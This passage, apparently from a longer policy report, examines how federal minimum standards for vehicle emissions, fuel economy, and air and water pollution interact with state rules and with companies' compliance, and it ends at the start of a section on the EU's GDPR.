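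General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler instead went to court to support the revocation of California's waiver. General Motors changed sides within weeks of Joe Biden's election in November 2020, before any rule had changed, and the other two followed early in 2021. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022. So the pressure toward stricter standards survived one hostile administration partly because carmakers expected the stricter rule to return.

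### Congress steps in

California next required zero-emission vehicles, including some plug-in hybrids, to make up 35 percent of new car sales in 2026 and 100 percent in 2035. The EPA granted a waiver in December 2024. Congress then cancelled it, along with waivers for two truck rules, in three resolutions that President Trump signed on June 12, 2025. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief.

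Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets both houses overturn an agency's rule by simple majority. The act also bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it, so a future president could not restore the waivers as Biden had done. California sued on the day of the signing, arguing that a waiver isn't a rule. The National Research Council reported in 2006 that the EPA had consistently held the same view.

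The truck makers' response shows how much their commitment to California's standards depended on expecting the rules to return. In July 2023 the largest of them signed the Clean Truck Partnership, promising to meet the state's truck standards whatever happened to its legal authority. In exchange, California gave them more time and looser near-term limits on nitrogen oxides. In August 2025, two months after the resolutions, Daimler, Volvo, Paccar and International sued to escape the agreement. California sued them for breach of contract in October, and at the end of that month a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the agreement.

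Cost may explain part of the difference from 2019. The car companies had promised to steadily improve vehicles they already sold in large numbers, whereas the truck rules required growing sales of electric trucks, which few haulage companies wanted to buy. But the truck makers knew this when they signed. The resolutions changed the penalty for breaking the agreement, and the promise to comply "regardless" lasted only about two years.

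California adopted emergency rules in September 2025 to fall back on its earlier standards. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers that earlier Democratic administrations had granted for cars, trucks and lawn equipment, one of them dating from 2009. The agency told a court that the Congressional Review Act prevents judges from interfering, according to Law360's *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*. Guillén (2026) reported in August, in *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump’s air waiver rollback*, that Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington had doubts about whether she could hear California's challenge.

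On September 2 Howell ruled for California and ordered the EPA to restore the earlier position as far as it could. She said the agency was asking her to "engage in Orwellian doublethink". Her order was preliminary and rested on a finding that California would probably win, according to *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress* (Mindock, 2026). The administration appealed on September 15. If the appeal succeeded, California would indefinitely lose the power to regulate tailpipe emissions, according to *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). California's separate case over the 2025 resolutions was still pending then.

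### The federal minimum disappears

The federal greenhouse gas limits ended even faster than California's. They all depended on the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health. On February 12, 2026, the agency rescinded the finding and repealed the limits. Massachusetts, California and other states challenged the decision in March, and the case was still undecided on November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

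The repeal left the federal limits on smog-forming pollutants in place. One reason may be that Congress wrote numerical limits for hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides into the Clean Air Act, while the greenhouse gas limits depended on a single agency finding that a later administration could withdraw. The age of the smog limits probably matters too. Carmakers have fitted catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, for half a century and would save little by removing them, whereas electric cars still require heavy new investment.

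On a plain reading, Section 209(a) bars states from setting emission standards for new cars even if there is no federal limit on the same pollutant. If the repeal stands and California also loses its waivers, no government in the United States could limit greenhouse gases from new cars without a new law or a new federal finding.

Carmakers have shown little wish to bring the federal limits back. A group of young plaintiffs asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continues. In June 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's largest trade group, replied that this would have "disastrous consequences" (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). Manufacturers warned that they might have to restrict sales of combustion cars to comply. They objected partly to a sudden change in the middle of a lawsuit, and also to long-term uncertainty.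 But plans had already shifted. In December 2025 Ford, which signed the 2019 agreement, announced about $19.5 billion in charges as it cut back its electric models.

### Would cars have become cleaner anyway?

Sceptics can credit better technology and higher fuel prices with much of the improvement, but fuel prices are a poor explanation for the fall in smog-forming pollutants, since a catalytic converter saves the driver no money. Technology was necessary, but the history of nitrogen oxide limits suggests it was not sufficient. Carmakers had to meet a limit of 0.4 grams per mile in California from 1982, but they successfully resisted one that strict in the rest of the country until 1994.

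Congress is a better rival explanation for the smog record. In 1970 it mandated 90 percent cuts in car emissions, which went far beyond anything California then required and pushed the industry towards the catalytic converter. California's influence is clearest in the first federal limits, which followed its own, and in the national low-emission programme, which carmakers offered because other states were copying California.

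Fuel prices explain more of the fall in carbon dioxide, since a car that burns less petrol emits less carbon dioxide. According to the EPA's annual figures, average emissions from new vehicles fell from 461 grams per mile in 2004 to 397 in 2009, before any federal greenhouse gas limit applied. Petrol prices rose for most of that period, and a recession followed. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, emissions fell by only 13 grams per mile in five years, even though the limits were tightening. Congress had also required new vehicles to average at least 35 miles per gallon by 2020 before California got its waiver. The 2009 agreement aimed for roughly that level by 2016, so a cautious estimate is that California brought that target forward by four years.

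However, better technology does not automatically make cars more efficient. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) estimates that the fuel economy of American cars could have risen by almost 60 percent between 1980 and 2006 if their weight and power had stayed the same. It rose by about 15 percent because manufacturers used most of the technical progress to build heavier and more powerful vehicles.

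Some of the technology also existed because of the rules. Companies that exceed an emission standard can often sell credits to those that fall short. In 2020, Tesla earned $1.58 billion from such credits under Californian, federal and foreign programmes, more than double its net profit of $721 million.

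## Federal fuel economy standards, where states may not go further

The companies that had to meet California's exhaust limits also had to meet a federal standard for fuel economy, measured in miles per gallon (mpg). No state, not even California, could set a stricter one. The two sets of rules covered the same manufacturers and largely the same vehicles, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of barring states from going further. The federal standard for cars reached 27.5 mpg in 1985 and was still 27.5 mpg in 2010.

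### A national standard without an exception

Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in December 1975, after an Arab oil embargo and a tripling of crude oil prices. According to *Automobile and Light Truck Fuel Economy* (Bamberger, 2003), the average new American car's fuel economy had fallen from 14.8 mpg in 1967 to 12.9 in 1974. The act set the minimum far above existing practice, requiring 18 mpg for 1978 models and 27.5 for 1985 and every later year. It left the standards for light trucks to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which had to set them at the "maximum feasible" level.

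The act's preemption clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, forbids states from adopting or enforcing any law "related to fuel economy standards" while a federal standard is in effect. The main exception covers vehicles that a state buys for its own use, so California could require its police cars to be efficient but couldn't require the same of family cars. Lawyers still disagree about how broadly to read "related to". Carmakers invoked the phrase against California's greenhouse gas limits, and NHTSA wrote a broad reading into its regulations in 2019. The agency later withdrew that reading in *Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Preemption*.

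### How the fleet average works

The standard applies to the average of all the cars a company sells in a model year, with a separate average for its light trucks. An individual model may fall short. Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, gives the formula, which is a harmonic mean:

$$\text{fleet average} = \frac{\text{total number of cars sold}}{\text{sum over models of (number sold} \div \text{mpg)}}$$

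Suppose a company sells 100,000 small cars that get 40 mpg and 100,000 large ones that get 20 mpg. If one car of each kind travels 40 miles, the small one burns one gallon and the large one burns two. Together they cover 80 miles on three gallons, which is 26.7 mpg rather than the ordinary average of 30, so the company misses the 27.5 mpg standard by about 0.8 mpg.

The original fine was \$5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. This company would owe \$40 per car, or \$8 million. It could comply by improving the large car from 20 to 21 mpg or the small one from 40 to 44, because a small mpg gain in an inefficient car saves as much fuel as a larger gain in an efficient one. It could also use credits from any of the previous three years in which it beat the standard, or borrow credits from the next three.

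### The standard stops moving

The car standard rose every year until 1985. By then oil prices had fallen, buyers were returning to larger cars, and manufacturers facing heavy fines petitioned for relief. NHTSA lowered the standard to 26 mpg for 1986 through 1988 and 26.5 for 1989. The standard returned to 27.5 in 1990.

A 1991 Senate proposal would have required each manufacturer to improve its cars' fuel economy by 40 percent by 2001, but a committee voted it down. In April 1994 NHTSA announced plans to set new truck standards for 1998 to 2006. Republicans won control of Congress that November, and the following year Congress attached a condition, known as a rider, to the Transportation Department's budget. The rider barred the department from spending money to "prepare, propose, or promulgate" any fuel economy standard that differed from the existing ones. Congress repeated it in the next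 five budgets.

Because the law requires a truck standard for every model year, NHTSA had to keep issuing rules that repeated the old standard of 20.7 mpg. NHTSA explained in *Light Truck Average Fuel Economy Standard, Model Year 2003* (2001) that it was not analysing what level would be appropriate, since the rider prevented it from acting on the answer.

With the last rider, Congress requested a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The academy concluded in July 2001 that manufacturers could improve the fuel economy of light trucks by more than 40 percent within 10 to 15 years, at a cost owners would recover over the vehicle's life. NHTSA then raised the truck standard to 22.2 mpg for 2007. But the House rejected a combined standard of 27.5 mpg for cars and trucks in 2001, and in 2003 the Senate voted 65 to 32 against requiring 40 mpg from cars.

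### What happened to the vehicles

In the EPA's trend data, the average fuel economy of new vehicles climbed quickly from 1975, peaked in 1987 and then declined gradually until 2004. The table shows the average for cars and light trucks combined in four model years.

| | 1975 | 1987 | 1997 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world fuel economy (mpg) | 13.1 | 22.1 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| Weight (pounds) | 4,060 | 3,220 | 3,727 | 4,142 |
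| Horsepower | 137 | 118 | 169 | 219 |
| Seconds from 0 to 60 mph | 14.1 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| Light trucks' share of sales | 19% | 28% | 42% | 50% |

These figures estimate fuel use on the road, and EPA's *Introduction to the Automotive Trends Report* cautions against comparing them with the laboratory values that decide compliance. Bamberger's compliance figures help to explain the decline. Between 1987 and 2001, the average for cars barely rose, from 28.5 to 28.6 mpg, and the average for trucks fell from 21.7 to 20.9. The combined average fell much further, from 26.2 to 24.4, mostly because buyers moved from cars to minivans and sport utility vehicles, most of which count as trucks. If trucks had kept their 1987 share of sales, the combined average for 2001 would have been about 25.9.

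Engineers were making progress all the while. Knittel's estimate that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent at constant weight and power, instead of 15, rests on data for nearly every model sold from 1980 to 2006 and an equation of this form:

$$\ln(\text{mpg}) = T_t + \beta_1 \ln(\text{weight}) + \beta_2 \ln(\text{horsepower}) + \beta_3 \ln(\text{torque}) + \ldots$$

The term $T_t$ measures how much further a vehicle of a given weight and power could travel on a gallon in year $t$. The other terms measure the fuel economy buyers gave up for size and speed. In cars, a 10 percent cut in weight is associated with over 4 percent better fuel economy, and a 10 percent cut in horsepower with 2.7 percent better. Between 1980 and 2004, the average new car's horsepower rose 80 percent and its weight rose 12 percent.

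Part of the estimated progress may reflect higher spending on technology, although Knittel's checks suggest that this bias is small. The estimates don't show whether drivers were worse off, since many wanted the power, but they rule out that manufacturers had run out of ways to save fuel. Progress was also fastest in the early 1980s, when petrol was expensive and the standards were rising, so the standstill may have slowed innovation as well as diverting it.

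### Above, at and below the minimum

Ford, General Motors and Chrysler met the standard but did not exceed it. Jacobsen treats them as companies that would have sold more large vehicles without the standard and adjusted their prices and sales just enough to comply. Toyota and Honda historically exceeded the standard, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. BMW and Mercedes-Benz, which sold relatively few cars in America, chose to pay the fines. Manufacturers paid roughly \$500 million in fines between 1983 and 1999.

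The fine was too low to explain by itself why American carmakers complied. Jacobsen infers that a violation would have exposed them to other harms, such as lawsuits, a damaged reputation or lost goodwill in Washington. Foreign makers of luxury cars had less to fear from these.

Carmakers complied partly on paper, through a bonus for vehicles that could also run on fuel that was mostly ethanol, whether or not anyone ever put ethanol in them. Drawing on a study of this bonus, *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (Anderson and Sallee, 2011), the Mackinac Center reports that each of the three Detroit companies would have missed the standard between 1993 and 2006 without it. Yet the companies did not use the bonus as fully as they could have, even though it cost them very little. Jacobsen points out that this suggests the standard hardly constrained them in the later years,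 when petrol was more expensive.

Companies above the minimum seem to have drifted towards it. Imported cars averaged 31.5 mpg in 1985 and 28.4 in 2001, while domestic cars rose from 26.3 to 28.8. These averages are imperfect evidence of a cap, because Japanese companies opened American factories and some of their efficient models then had enough American content to count as domestic. Jacobsen's model offers better evidence that companies used their room above the standard. In the model, the Detroit companies sold fewer large, powerful vehicles in order to comply, and companies that were above the standard or willing to pay fines responded by selling more of them.

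The way NHTSA set truck standards also gave manufacturers a reason to understate the fuel economy they could achieve. The agency usually acted only 18 months before a model year, when it could do little more than ratify the manufacturers' own projections, so a company that projected a good result risked being required to achieve it. In 2002 NHTSA wrote that some manufacturers could probably do better than they projected, but this does not prove that they were deliberately projecting low.

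### Reform and retreat

In 2007, with petrol prices rising, Congress required cars and trucks together to average 35 mpg by 2020. Knittel calculated that manufacturers could meet this by reversing less than a quarter of the growth in weight and power since 1980. The act also let companies sell surplus credits to competitors, which gave Toyota and Honda a reason to keep exceeding the standard. From 2012, a vehicle's target depended on its footprint, the area between its wheels, so companies that sold larger vehicles had lower targets.

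After two decades at 27.5 mpg, the standards rose quickly. In 2022, NHTSA set a target of about 49 mpg for 2026 models, and in 2024 it set one of 50.4 mpg for 2031. New vehicles averaged a record 27.2 mpg on the road in 2024, 41 percent more than in 2004, according to EPA's *Highlights of the Automotive Trends Report*. Without battery-electric and plug-in hybrid models, the average would have been 1.7 mpg lower. General Motors, which had once taken care to comply, paid \$128.2 million in fines for 2016 and 2017, according to Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025).

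The Detroit companies' trade group asked for relief, and in 2025 Congress ended the penalties. NHTSA then said it would impose no fines for any model year since 2022, according to Particle News' *US sets 34.5 mpg proposal by 2031*. Ending the fines also weakened the market for credits, because a company that pays nothing for missing the standard has no reason to buy them.

NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed in September 2026, rewrites the standards for model years 2022 to 2031, including years whose cars were already on the road. NHTSA expects an average of 34.9 mpg in 2031 instead of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). The new average is roughly what Congress had ordered for 2020. The agency argues that the old standards exceeded its legal authority and distorted what manufacturers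 built. It estimated that a similar proposal in December 2025 would cut the average vehicle's price by about \$930 and raise fuel consumption by about 100 billion gallons through 2050.

A fuel economy standard without a fine is still "in effect" under the ordinary meaning of the preemption clause, so states still may not set their own. Unless the courts restore the EPA's greenhouse gas limits, carmakers can ignore the federal targets without being fined.

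### Did the bar on states cause the standstill?

Cheap petrol is a serious rival explanation for the lack of improvement. Its real price fell by 30 percent between 1980 and 2004, which gave buyers less reason to care about fuel economy. When the price rose by more than 70 percent from 2004 to 2008, the fuel economy of new vehicles improved by about 10 percent, even though the car standard had not changed. However, cheap petrol cannot easily explain why the average for cars stayed near 28.5 mpg through the 1990s instead of falling. Bamberger notes that this suggests the standard was holding the average up. For cars, then, the minimum probably prevented a decline without producing any improvement.

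The law played some part in the shift to trucks. Buyers liked the room and the four-wheel drive, but the weaker truck standard also made large vehicles easier to sell if they qualified as trucks. California faced the same problem with exhaust limits, and in November 1998 its regulators voted to hold most sport utility vehicles to the limits for cars, starting with 2004 models. At that time the rider prevented NHTSA from even studying a stricter fuel economy standard for trucks, and no state could set one instead.

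The bar on states cannot have caused the standstill by itself, because it was also in force during the rapid increases before 1985 and after 2010. The difference was whether the federal government updated the standard. The riders account for only part of the delay. They covered six budget years, but NHTSA also left the car standard unchanged before and after them, while Congress repeatedly voted against raising it. The federal limit on nitrogen oxides also stayed the same from 1982 to 1994, but California kept a stricter one in force throughout. The bar on state fuel economy standards did little damage while the federal government was tightening its own, but when it stopped, states could not set stricter ones.

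It is less certain that states would have set stricter standards if allowed. Lower oil imports and carbon emissions mostly benefit people outside the state, whereas less smog benefits its own residents. A carmaker could also have offset efficient sales in California by selling less efficient vehicles in other states, as it could under the greenhouse gas rules. But California passed its greenhouse gas law in 2002, while the federal car standard was still frozen, and thirteen states moved to copy the resulting limits despite the legal risk. Without the preemption clause, states would probably have put pressure on Congress a few years earlier, but there is little sign that they would have done so in the early 1990s, when petrol was cheap and climate policy had few supporters.

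## Federal water and air pollution minimums and what states and firms add to them

The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 set minimum national standards for pollution from factories, power plants and sewage works. Unlike the fuel economy law, they let every state set stricter ones. After half a century, there is plenty of evidence on how often states and companies do more than the laws require.

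### From a national limit to a plant's permit

Under the Clean Water Act, nobody may discharge pollutants from a pipe or ditch into protected waters without a permit. The EPA studies an industry, picks a treatment technology that its better plants use or could afford, and works out how clean that technology makes the wastewater. It sets the industry's limit at that level, often in pounds of pollutant per thousand pounds of product. A plant may use any technology that meets the limit.

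A permit writer, usually a state official, then turns the industry limit into one for a particular plant. Suppose the EPA allows 8 pounds of a pollutant per 1,000 pounds of paper pulp. A mill that makes 2 million pounds of pulp a day may discharge 16,000 pounds of it a day. If the river would still fail the state's water quality standards, the permit writer has to set a lower limit.

By 2002, 45 states had taken over this work from the EPA, according to *Environmental Federalism* (Millimet, 2013). State officials have a lot of discretion in practice. In 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some permits allowed more than ten times as much pollution as others for plants of similar size.

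Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets ambient standards, which are maximum concentrations of six common pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. The agency also sets emission limits for new plants, industry by industry. States may set stricter standards and limits of their own.

### How many states go further

The political scientist Matthew Potoski surveyed state air agencies in 1998, and 38 responded. Eleven had a stricter ambient standard than the EPA's for at least one of the six pollutants, and eight had stricter limits for new plants. Potoski concluded that states strengthen their programmes when citizens demand it and do not weaken them under economic pressure. The economist Wallace Oates was less impressed by the same figures because most states had simply adopted the federal standards. Millimet reports that Oates thought they did so because those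 standards were already "extraordinarily stringent".

Oates's explanation affects how to interpret the other 27 states. If the federal standard is already stricter than a state would have chosen, the state's decision not to exceed it doesn't show that the minimum kept the state's standard low. The minimum may even have raised the state's standard.

Some state legislatures have forbidden their own agencies from setting stricter rules than the federal government's. The Environmental Law Institute's *State Constraints* (2013) examined the laws of all fifty states and found 28 that limit agencies' power to regulate water more strictly than the Clean Water Act does. Thirteen had outright bans on at least some subjects, and 23 allowed stricter rules only under certain conditions (eight states had both). South Dakota's ban, arguably the broadest, covers any matter on which a federal rule governs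 "an essentially similar subject or issue".

Another 8 states had only property-rights laws, which can require an agency to compensate landowners or study the effect on their property before it regulates. That brought the total to 36 states with some legal obstacle to stricter water rules. A 2022 update by the Environmental Law Institute still counted 27 states with limits on rules that would fill gaps in federal protection.

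A state ban of this kind is a cap in practice, but the bans seem to matter less than their number suggests. In the Environmental Law Institute's state-by-state results, half of the states with a stringency law (14 of 28) protected at least some waters that federal law didn't clearly cover, and so did half of the states without one (11 of 22).

One reason is that these laws bind agencies, while a legislature can always pass a new statute. Their wording is also open to argument. Protecting more kinds of wetland may not count as regulating "more stringently", and some of the laws apply only where a federal rule on the subject exists. The broad bans look more effective. Of the seven states that had one, only North Carolina and Wisconsin protected additional waters.

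### What states did when the federal minimum shrank

In *Sackett v. EPA*, a ruling from May 2023, the Supreme Court limited federal wetland protection to wetlands with a "continuous surface connection" to other protected waters. Many wetlands that stand apart from rivers and lakes lost federal protection, as did many streams that are dry for part of the year. A developer no longer needs a federal permit to fill such a wetland, though state law may still require a permit. Because the ruling took effect in every state at once, it is a natural experiment in what states do without a federal minimum.

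After the Supreme Court narrowed federal water protection, Colorado's legislature created a permit programme for dredging and filling in 2024, and New Mexico passed a water pollution permit law in 2025. Cohen (2026), in *Colorado, New Mexico step in after Supreme Court shrank water protection*, describes both as restoring protection that the ruling removed. When the Environmental Law Institute surveyed the states, neither protected more waters than federal law required, and Colorado was among those with stringency laws. The old federal minimum had apparently been a substitute for state law in both states.

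Other states reduced their own wetland protections. North Carolina had written its own wetland rules after an earlier Supreme Court decision narrowed federal protection. In June 2023, a month after *Sackett*, its legislature overrode the governor's veto and limited state protection to the wetlands that federal law still covered. Indiana, which had also added protections after the earlier decision, weakened its wetland law in 2021 and again in 2024.

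Tennessee followed in May 2025 with a law that restricts permit and mitigation requirements for certain "isolated" wetlands. (Mitigation means restoring or creating wetlands elsewhere to make up for the damage.) Campbell-Ferrari and Foster (2026), in *Protecting Clean Water at the State Level After Sackett*, cite an estimate that 94 percent of the state's isolated wetlands are smaller than two acres, the size range in which the law weakens the rules.

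Their report, written for two groups that campaign for clean water, also covers three states that did very little to replace the lost federal protection. Agencies in Arkansas, Mississippi and Missouri already have broad authority over state waters but don't appear to have used it fully. A 2024 bill to add wetlands to Mississippi's definition of state waters died in committee. Missouri legislators introduced bills in 2024 and 2026 to weaken state protection, and the 2024 bill stalled after a hearing.

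Money is part of the reason. Missouri's water protection programme got about 59 percent of its 2025 budget from federal funds. The president's 2026 budget proposed eliminating most grants of this kind. Congress kept them, but a state that fears losing its existing programme is unlikely to start another.

These eight states aren't a representative sample of all fifty, and states such as California, which already protected more waters, had less reason to act. Among the eight, though, Democrats controlled the two legislatures that filled the gap, and Republicans controlled the other six. This fits Potoski's finding that states respond to what their citizens want, and it suggests that a minimum standard matters most where local support for it is weak.

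The federal minimum may shrink again. The EPA and the Army proposed a new definition of protected waters in November 2025 and took comments on a supplement until October 9, 2026, according to *How Wetlands Protection Narrowed After Sackett* (Jones, 2026). On December 2, the EPA announced a final rule on state certification (EPA, 2026). Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a federal agency can't license a project that may discharge into protected waters unless the state certifies it or waives its right to. States have used this power to impose conditions on dams and pipelines or to block them.

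The new rule limits the state's review to whether the discharge itself will meet water quality requirements. States also may no longer ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit a request, a step that could restart the one-year deadline (Headwaters Wire, *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews*, 2026). States can still set stricter water standards, but they lose some influence over federally licensed projects.

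### Do states drag each other down or pull each other up?

In a race to the bottom, states loosen their rules to attract industry until all have weaker rules than they would choose if they could agree. Fear of such a race has long been a leading argument for federal minimums. Richard Revesz argued against this reasoning in a 1992 law review article and again in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997).

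In this argument, states compete much like shops. A state that relaxes its air rules gains jobs and tax revenue, but its residents breathe dirtier air. A government that serves its residents will stop relaxing the rules when further harm would outweigh further income. Other states make the same calculation, so competition alone gives none of them a reason to relax their rules past that point. Revesz added that a federal minimum would not end the competition, because states could still offer lower taxes or weaker rules in other fields.

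Swire replied that repealing the federal minimums would probably lead to significant failures. Oates and Robert Schwab published the economic model behind Revesz's position in 1988. It depends on strong assumptions: governments maximise their residents' welfare, no state is large enough to affect the return on capital, and pollution stays where it is produced.

Pollution often crosses state lines, and Revesz accepted that this can justify federal rules. Banzhaf and Chupp simulated air pollution from American power plants under different policies. Compared with the best possible policy for each state, a uniform national policy reduced welfare by 0.2 percent, while letting each state pursue its own interest reduced it by 31.5 percent. Rivers have the same problem even with a federal minimum. Using data from 501 monitoring stations, Hilary Sigman found that water quality was about 4 percent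 lower downstream of states that had taken over permitting from the EPA.

The history before federal control doesn't settle the argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that air quality was already improving rapidly before 1970, especially in cities. The evidence on water is less favorable to Revesz's side. Before the 1972 act, a Senate committee studied water pollution control for two years and found it "inadequate in every vital aspect".

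President Ronald Reagan gave states more control over environmental policy in the 1980s, and several studies looked for a decline afterwards. They found little sign of one, and some found falling emissions and higher spending on pollution control. But the federal minimums stayed in force, so these studies can't show what would have happened without them.

More direct tests examine how a state reacts when its neighbours become more or less strict. Fredriksson and Millimet, who also studied California's influence, published one in 2002 that covered the 48 contiguous states from 1977 to 1994. They measured strictness by what manufacturers spent on pollution control, adjusted for each state's mix of industries. A state responded to a change in a neighbour's strictness only if that neighbour was stricter to begin with, so strict states did not loosen when laxer neighbours did.

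Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the reverse for surface-mining law in 23 states, which adjusted their enforcement only when their competitors were laxer. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, later examined 35 years of state enforcement of mining and air pollution rules and again found the pattern expected in a race to the bottom. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents.

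These results may be compatible, because Fredriksson and Millimet measured the costs that companies bore, which partly reflect written standards, whereas the other two studies counted what inspectors did. A federal minimum stops a state from setting its written standard any lower, but the state can still inspect less often or let violations pass, which voters are less likely to notice. This explanation is tentative because the studies also cover different periods and industries.

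State officials report some downward pressure. David Konisky surveyed senior managers in state environmental agencies in 2005, and about a third replied. Almost 60 percent said that concern about the effect on industry was a fairly or very important reason for discouraging or opposing a stricter standard. A little over 25 percent said it was a fairly or very important reason for allowing more pollution. On this evidence, competition makes states reluctant to go beyond the minimum more often than it makes them loosen their rules.

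The aftermath of *Sackett* offers some support to both sides. If states mainly followed their residents' preferences, as Revesz argued, their rules should have diverged when the federal minimum shrank, and they did. A race to the bottom should eventually lead stricter states to loosen their rules too. Colorado and New Mexico show no sign of that yet, but only three years have passed. In Tennessee and North Carolina, it is hard to tell whether legislators feared losing developers to other states or valued wetlands less than new buildings.

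### Why plants discharge less than the law allows

Many plants stay far below their permitted limits. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states for 168 months between 1990 and 2004. They looked at suspended solids and at organic matter that uses up the oxygen in a river. On average, the mills discharged less than 40 percent of the organic matter and about 30 percent of the solids that their permits allowed. In a typical month, about 1 percent of the mills broke a limit.

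A large part of the gap is a safety margin. Mills clean their wastewater with microorganisms, which are sensitive to temperature, acidity and oxygen supply, so the same equipment performs better in some months than in others. Suppose a mill's monthly discharge follows a bell curve around its target, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the legal limit. To exceed the limit in only one month out of a hundred, the manager has to aim for 53 percent of the limit. For one month out of a thousand, the target falls to 38 percent.

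Even a wide margin below the limit did not always prevent violations. About half of the violations for organic matter came from mills whose median discharge was less than half of what they were allowed.

If mills keep the margin to avoid fines, it should grow when fines seem more likely, and Shimshack and Ward found that it did. In the year after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state cut their discharges of organic matter by about 6 percent and of solids by about 8 percent. Even mills far below their limits responded, although those closer to the limit generally did more. The states had imposed only 39 such fines in the whole period, averaging about \$32,700.

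We can write the manager's calculation as $P \times F'(z)$, where $P$ is the chance that the state will punish a violation, $z$ is the mill's target discharge, and $F'(z)$ is how much the expected penalty for violations rises if the mill raises that target slightly. A fine on another mill raises the manager's estimate of $P$. As the formula predicts, mills whose discharges of organic matter were more likely to exceed the limit by chance reacted more strongly to a fine elsewhere. Solids didn't follow this pattern, but treatment removes both pollutants together, so some of the reduction in solids was probably a by-product of reducing organic matter.

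The fines could have coincided with something else, such as an economic slowdown. Shimshack and Ward checked this by randomly reassigning the fines among the mills, and the effect almost disappeared.

Over-compliance of this kind depends on the legal minimum and on the belief that someone will enforce it. A state that stops issuing fines could therefore lose some of the extra reduction even if its permits stay the same. Shimshack and Ward explain changes in the margin below the limit, but they don't claim to explain why average discharges were so low to begin with. Other researchers have pointed to pressure from customers and local communities. In an earlier study, McClelland and Horowitz rejected the idea that the extra cleaning costs mills practically nothing.

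Another possible reason is that the federal limits on these two pollutants from existing mills were old. Most date from the 1970s and 1980s, and treatment improved afterwards, so a mill with ordinary modern equipment could appear to be a leader.

### Limits that nobody revises

The Clean Water Act requires the EPA to review its industrial discharge limits at least every five years and revise them if appropriate. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, reported in 2022 that the agency had not updated two-thirds of them in more than thirty years.

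Power plants show how a limit can become outdated. The EPA set limits on their wastewater in 1982 and left them largely unchanged until 2015. During that time, many coal plants installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from chimney smoke but leave toxic metals in the wastewater. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 2015 rule because they still allowed plants to treat some of the waste with settling ponds, the technology of 1982.

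This record fits poorly with Buzbee's argument that floors make outdated rules easier to correct. States were always free to write stricter industrial limits, yet the EPA's limits still became outdated. Cost is a likely reason, since a state writing its own limit for oil refineries would have to repeat the EPA's study of the industry for perhaps a handful of plants. Many state agencies would also have to get past state laws that restrict rules stricter than the federal ones. The freedom to exceed a floor is less useful when it requires expertise that only the federal government has.

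The EPA bases its limits on what good plants achieve, so the best plants have a reason to hold back, but a weak one if the next revision is decades away. Mills would also find it hard to hide their results, because they must report their discharges every month and employees who falsify the figures can go to prison.

Ambient air standards have changed more. The Clean Air Act also requires the EPA to review them every five years, and health and environmental groups have repeatedly sued the agency for missing the deadline. The annual limit for fine particles fell from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024, although the EPA asked a court in 2025 to throw out the 2024 limit. For water, a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the EPA could decide whether to consider new technology in its regular reviews. Deadlines that outsiders can enforce in court seem to have done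 more to keep federal minimums up to date than states' freedom to exceed them.

### The exemption for old plants

A minimum can also fall behind because it applies only to new facilities. In 1970 Congress required new factories and power plants to meet national emission limits but left existing ones mostly to the states. Adding controls to an old plant costs more than building them into a new one, and legislators expected the old plants to close soon.

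The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old coal plants open, because an old plant without a scrubber could produce electricity more cheaply than a new plant that had to have one. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found in 1993 that regulation had increased the average age of electric utilities' equipment, though they couldn't detect a clear effect on total emissions.

Congress tried to limit the exemption in 1977 by requiring modern controls when an owner substantially modified an old plant. Owners and regulators then argued for decades over which projects were modifications and which were routine repairs. In 1999 the federal government sued seven electric utilities, accusing them of rebuilding old coal plants without installing the controls. Congress had already addressed sulphur dioxide more directly in 1990, twenty years after the original exemption, by capping total emissions from power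 plants and requiring old and new plants alike to hold a permit for every ton they emitted.

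## The EU's data protection regulation and companies outside Europe

A company whose website serves people in many countries can follow the strictest country's rules everywhere or only where they apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, made companies all over the world choose between these options, and researchers have measured what many of them did.

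### What the regulation requires and whom it binds

Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, from a home address to a list of the pages someone has read online. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, to use this data, and may collect only what its purpose requires. People can demand a copy of their data and correct mistakes in it. In many cases they can also make the organisation delete the data or hand it over in a form they can take to a competitor.

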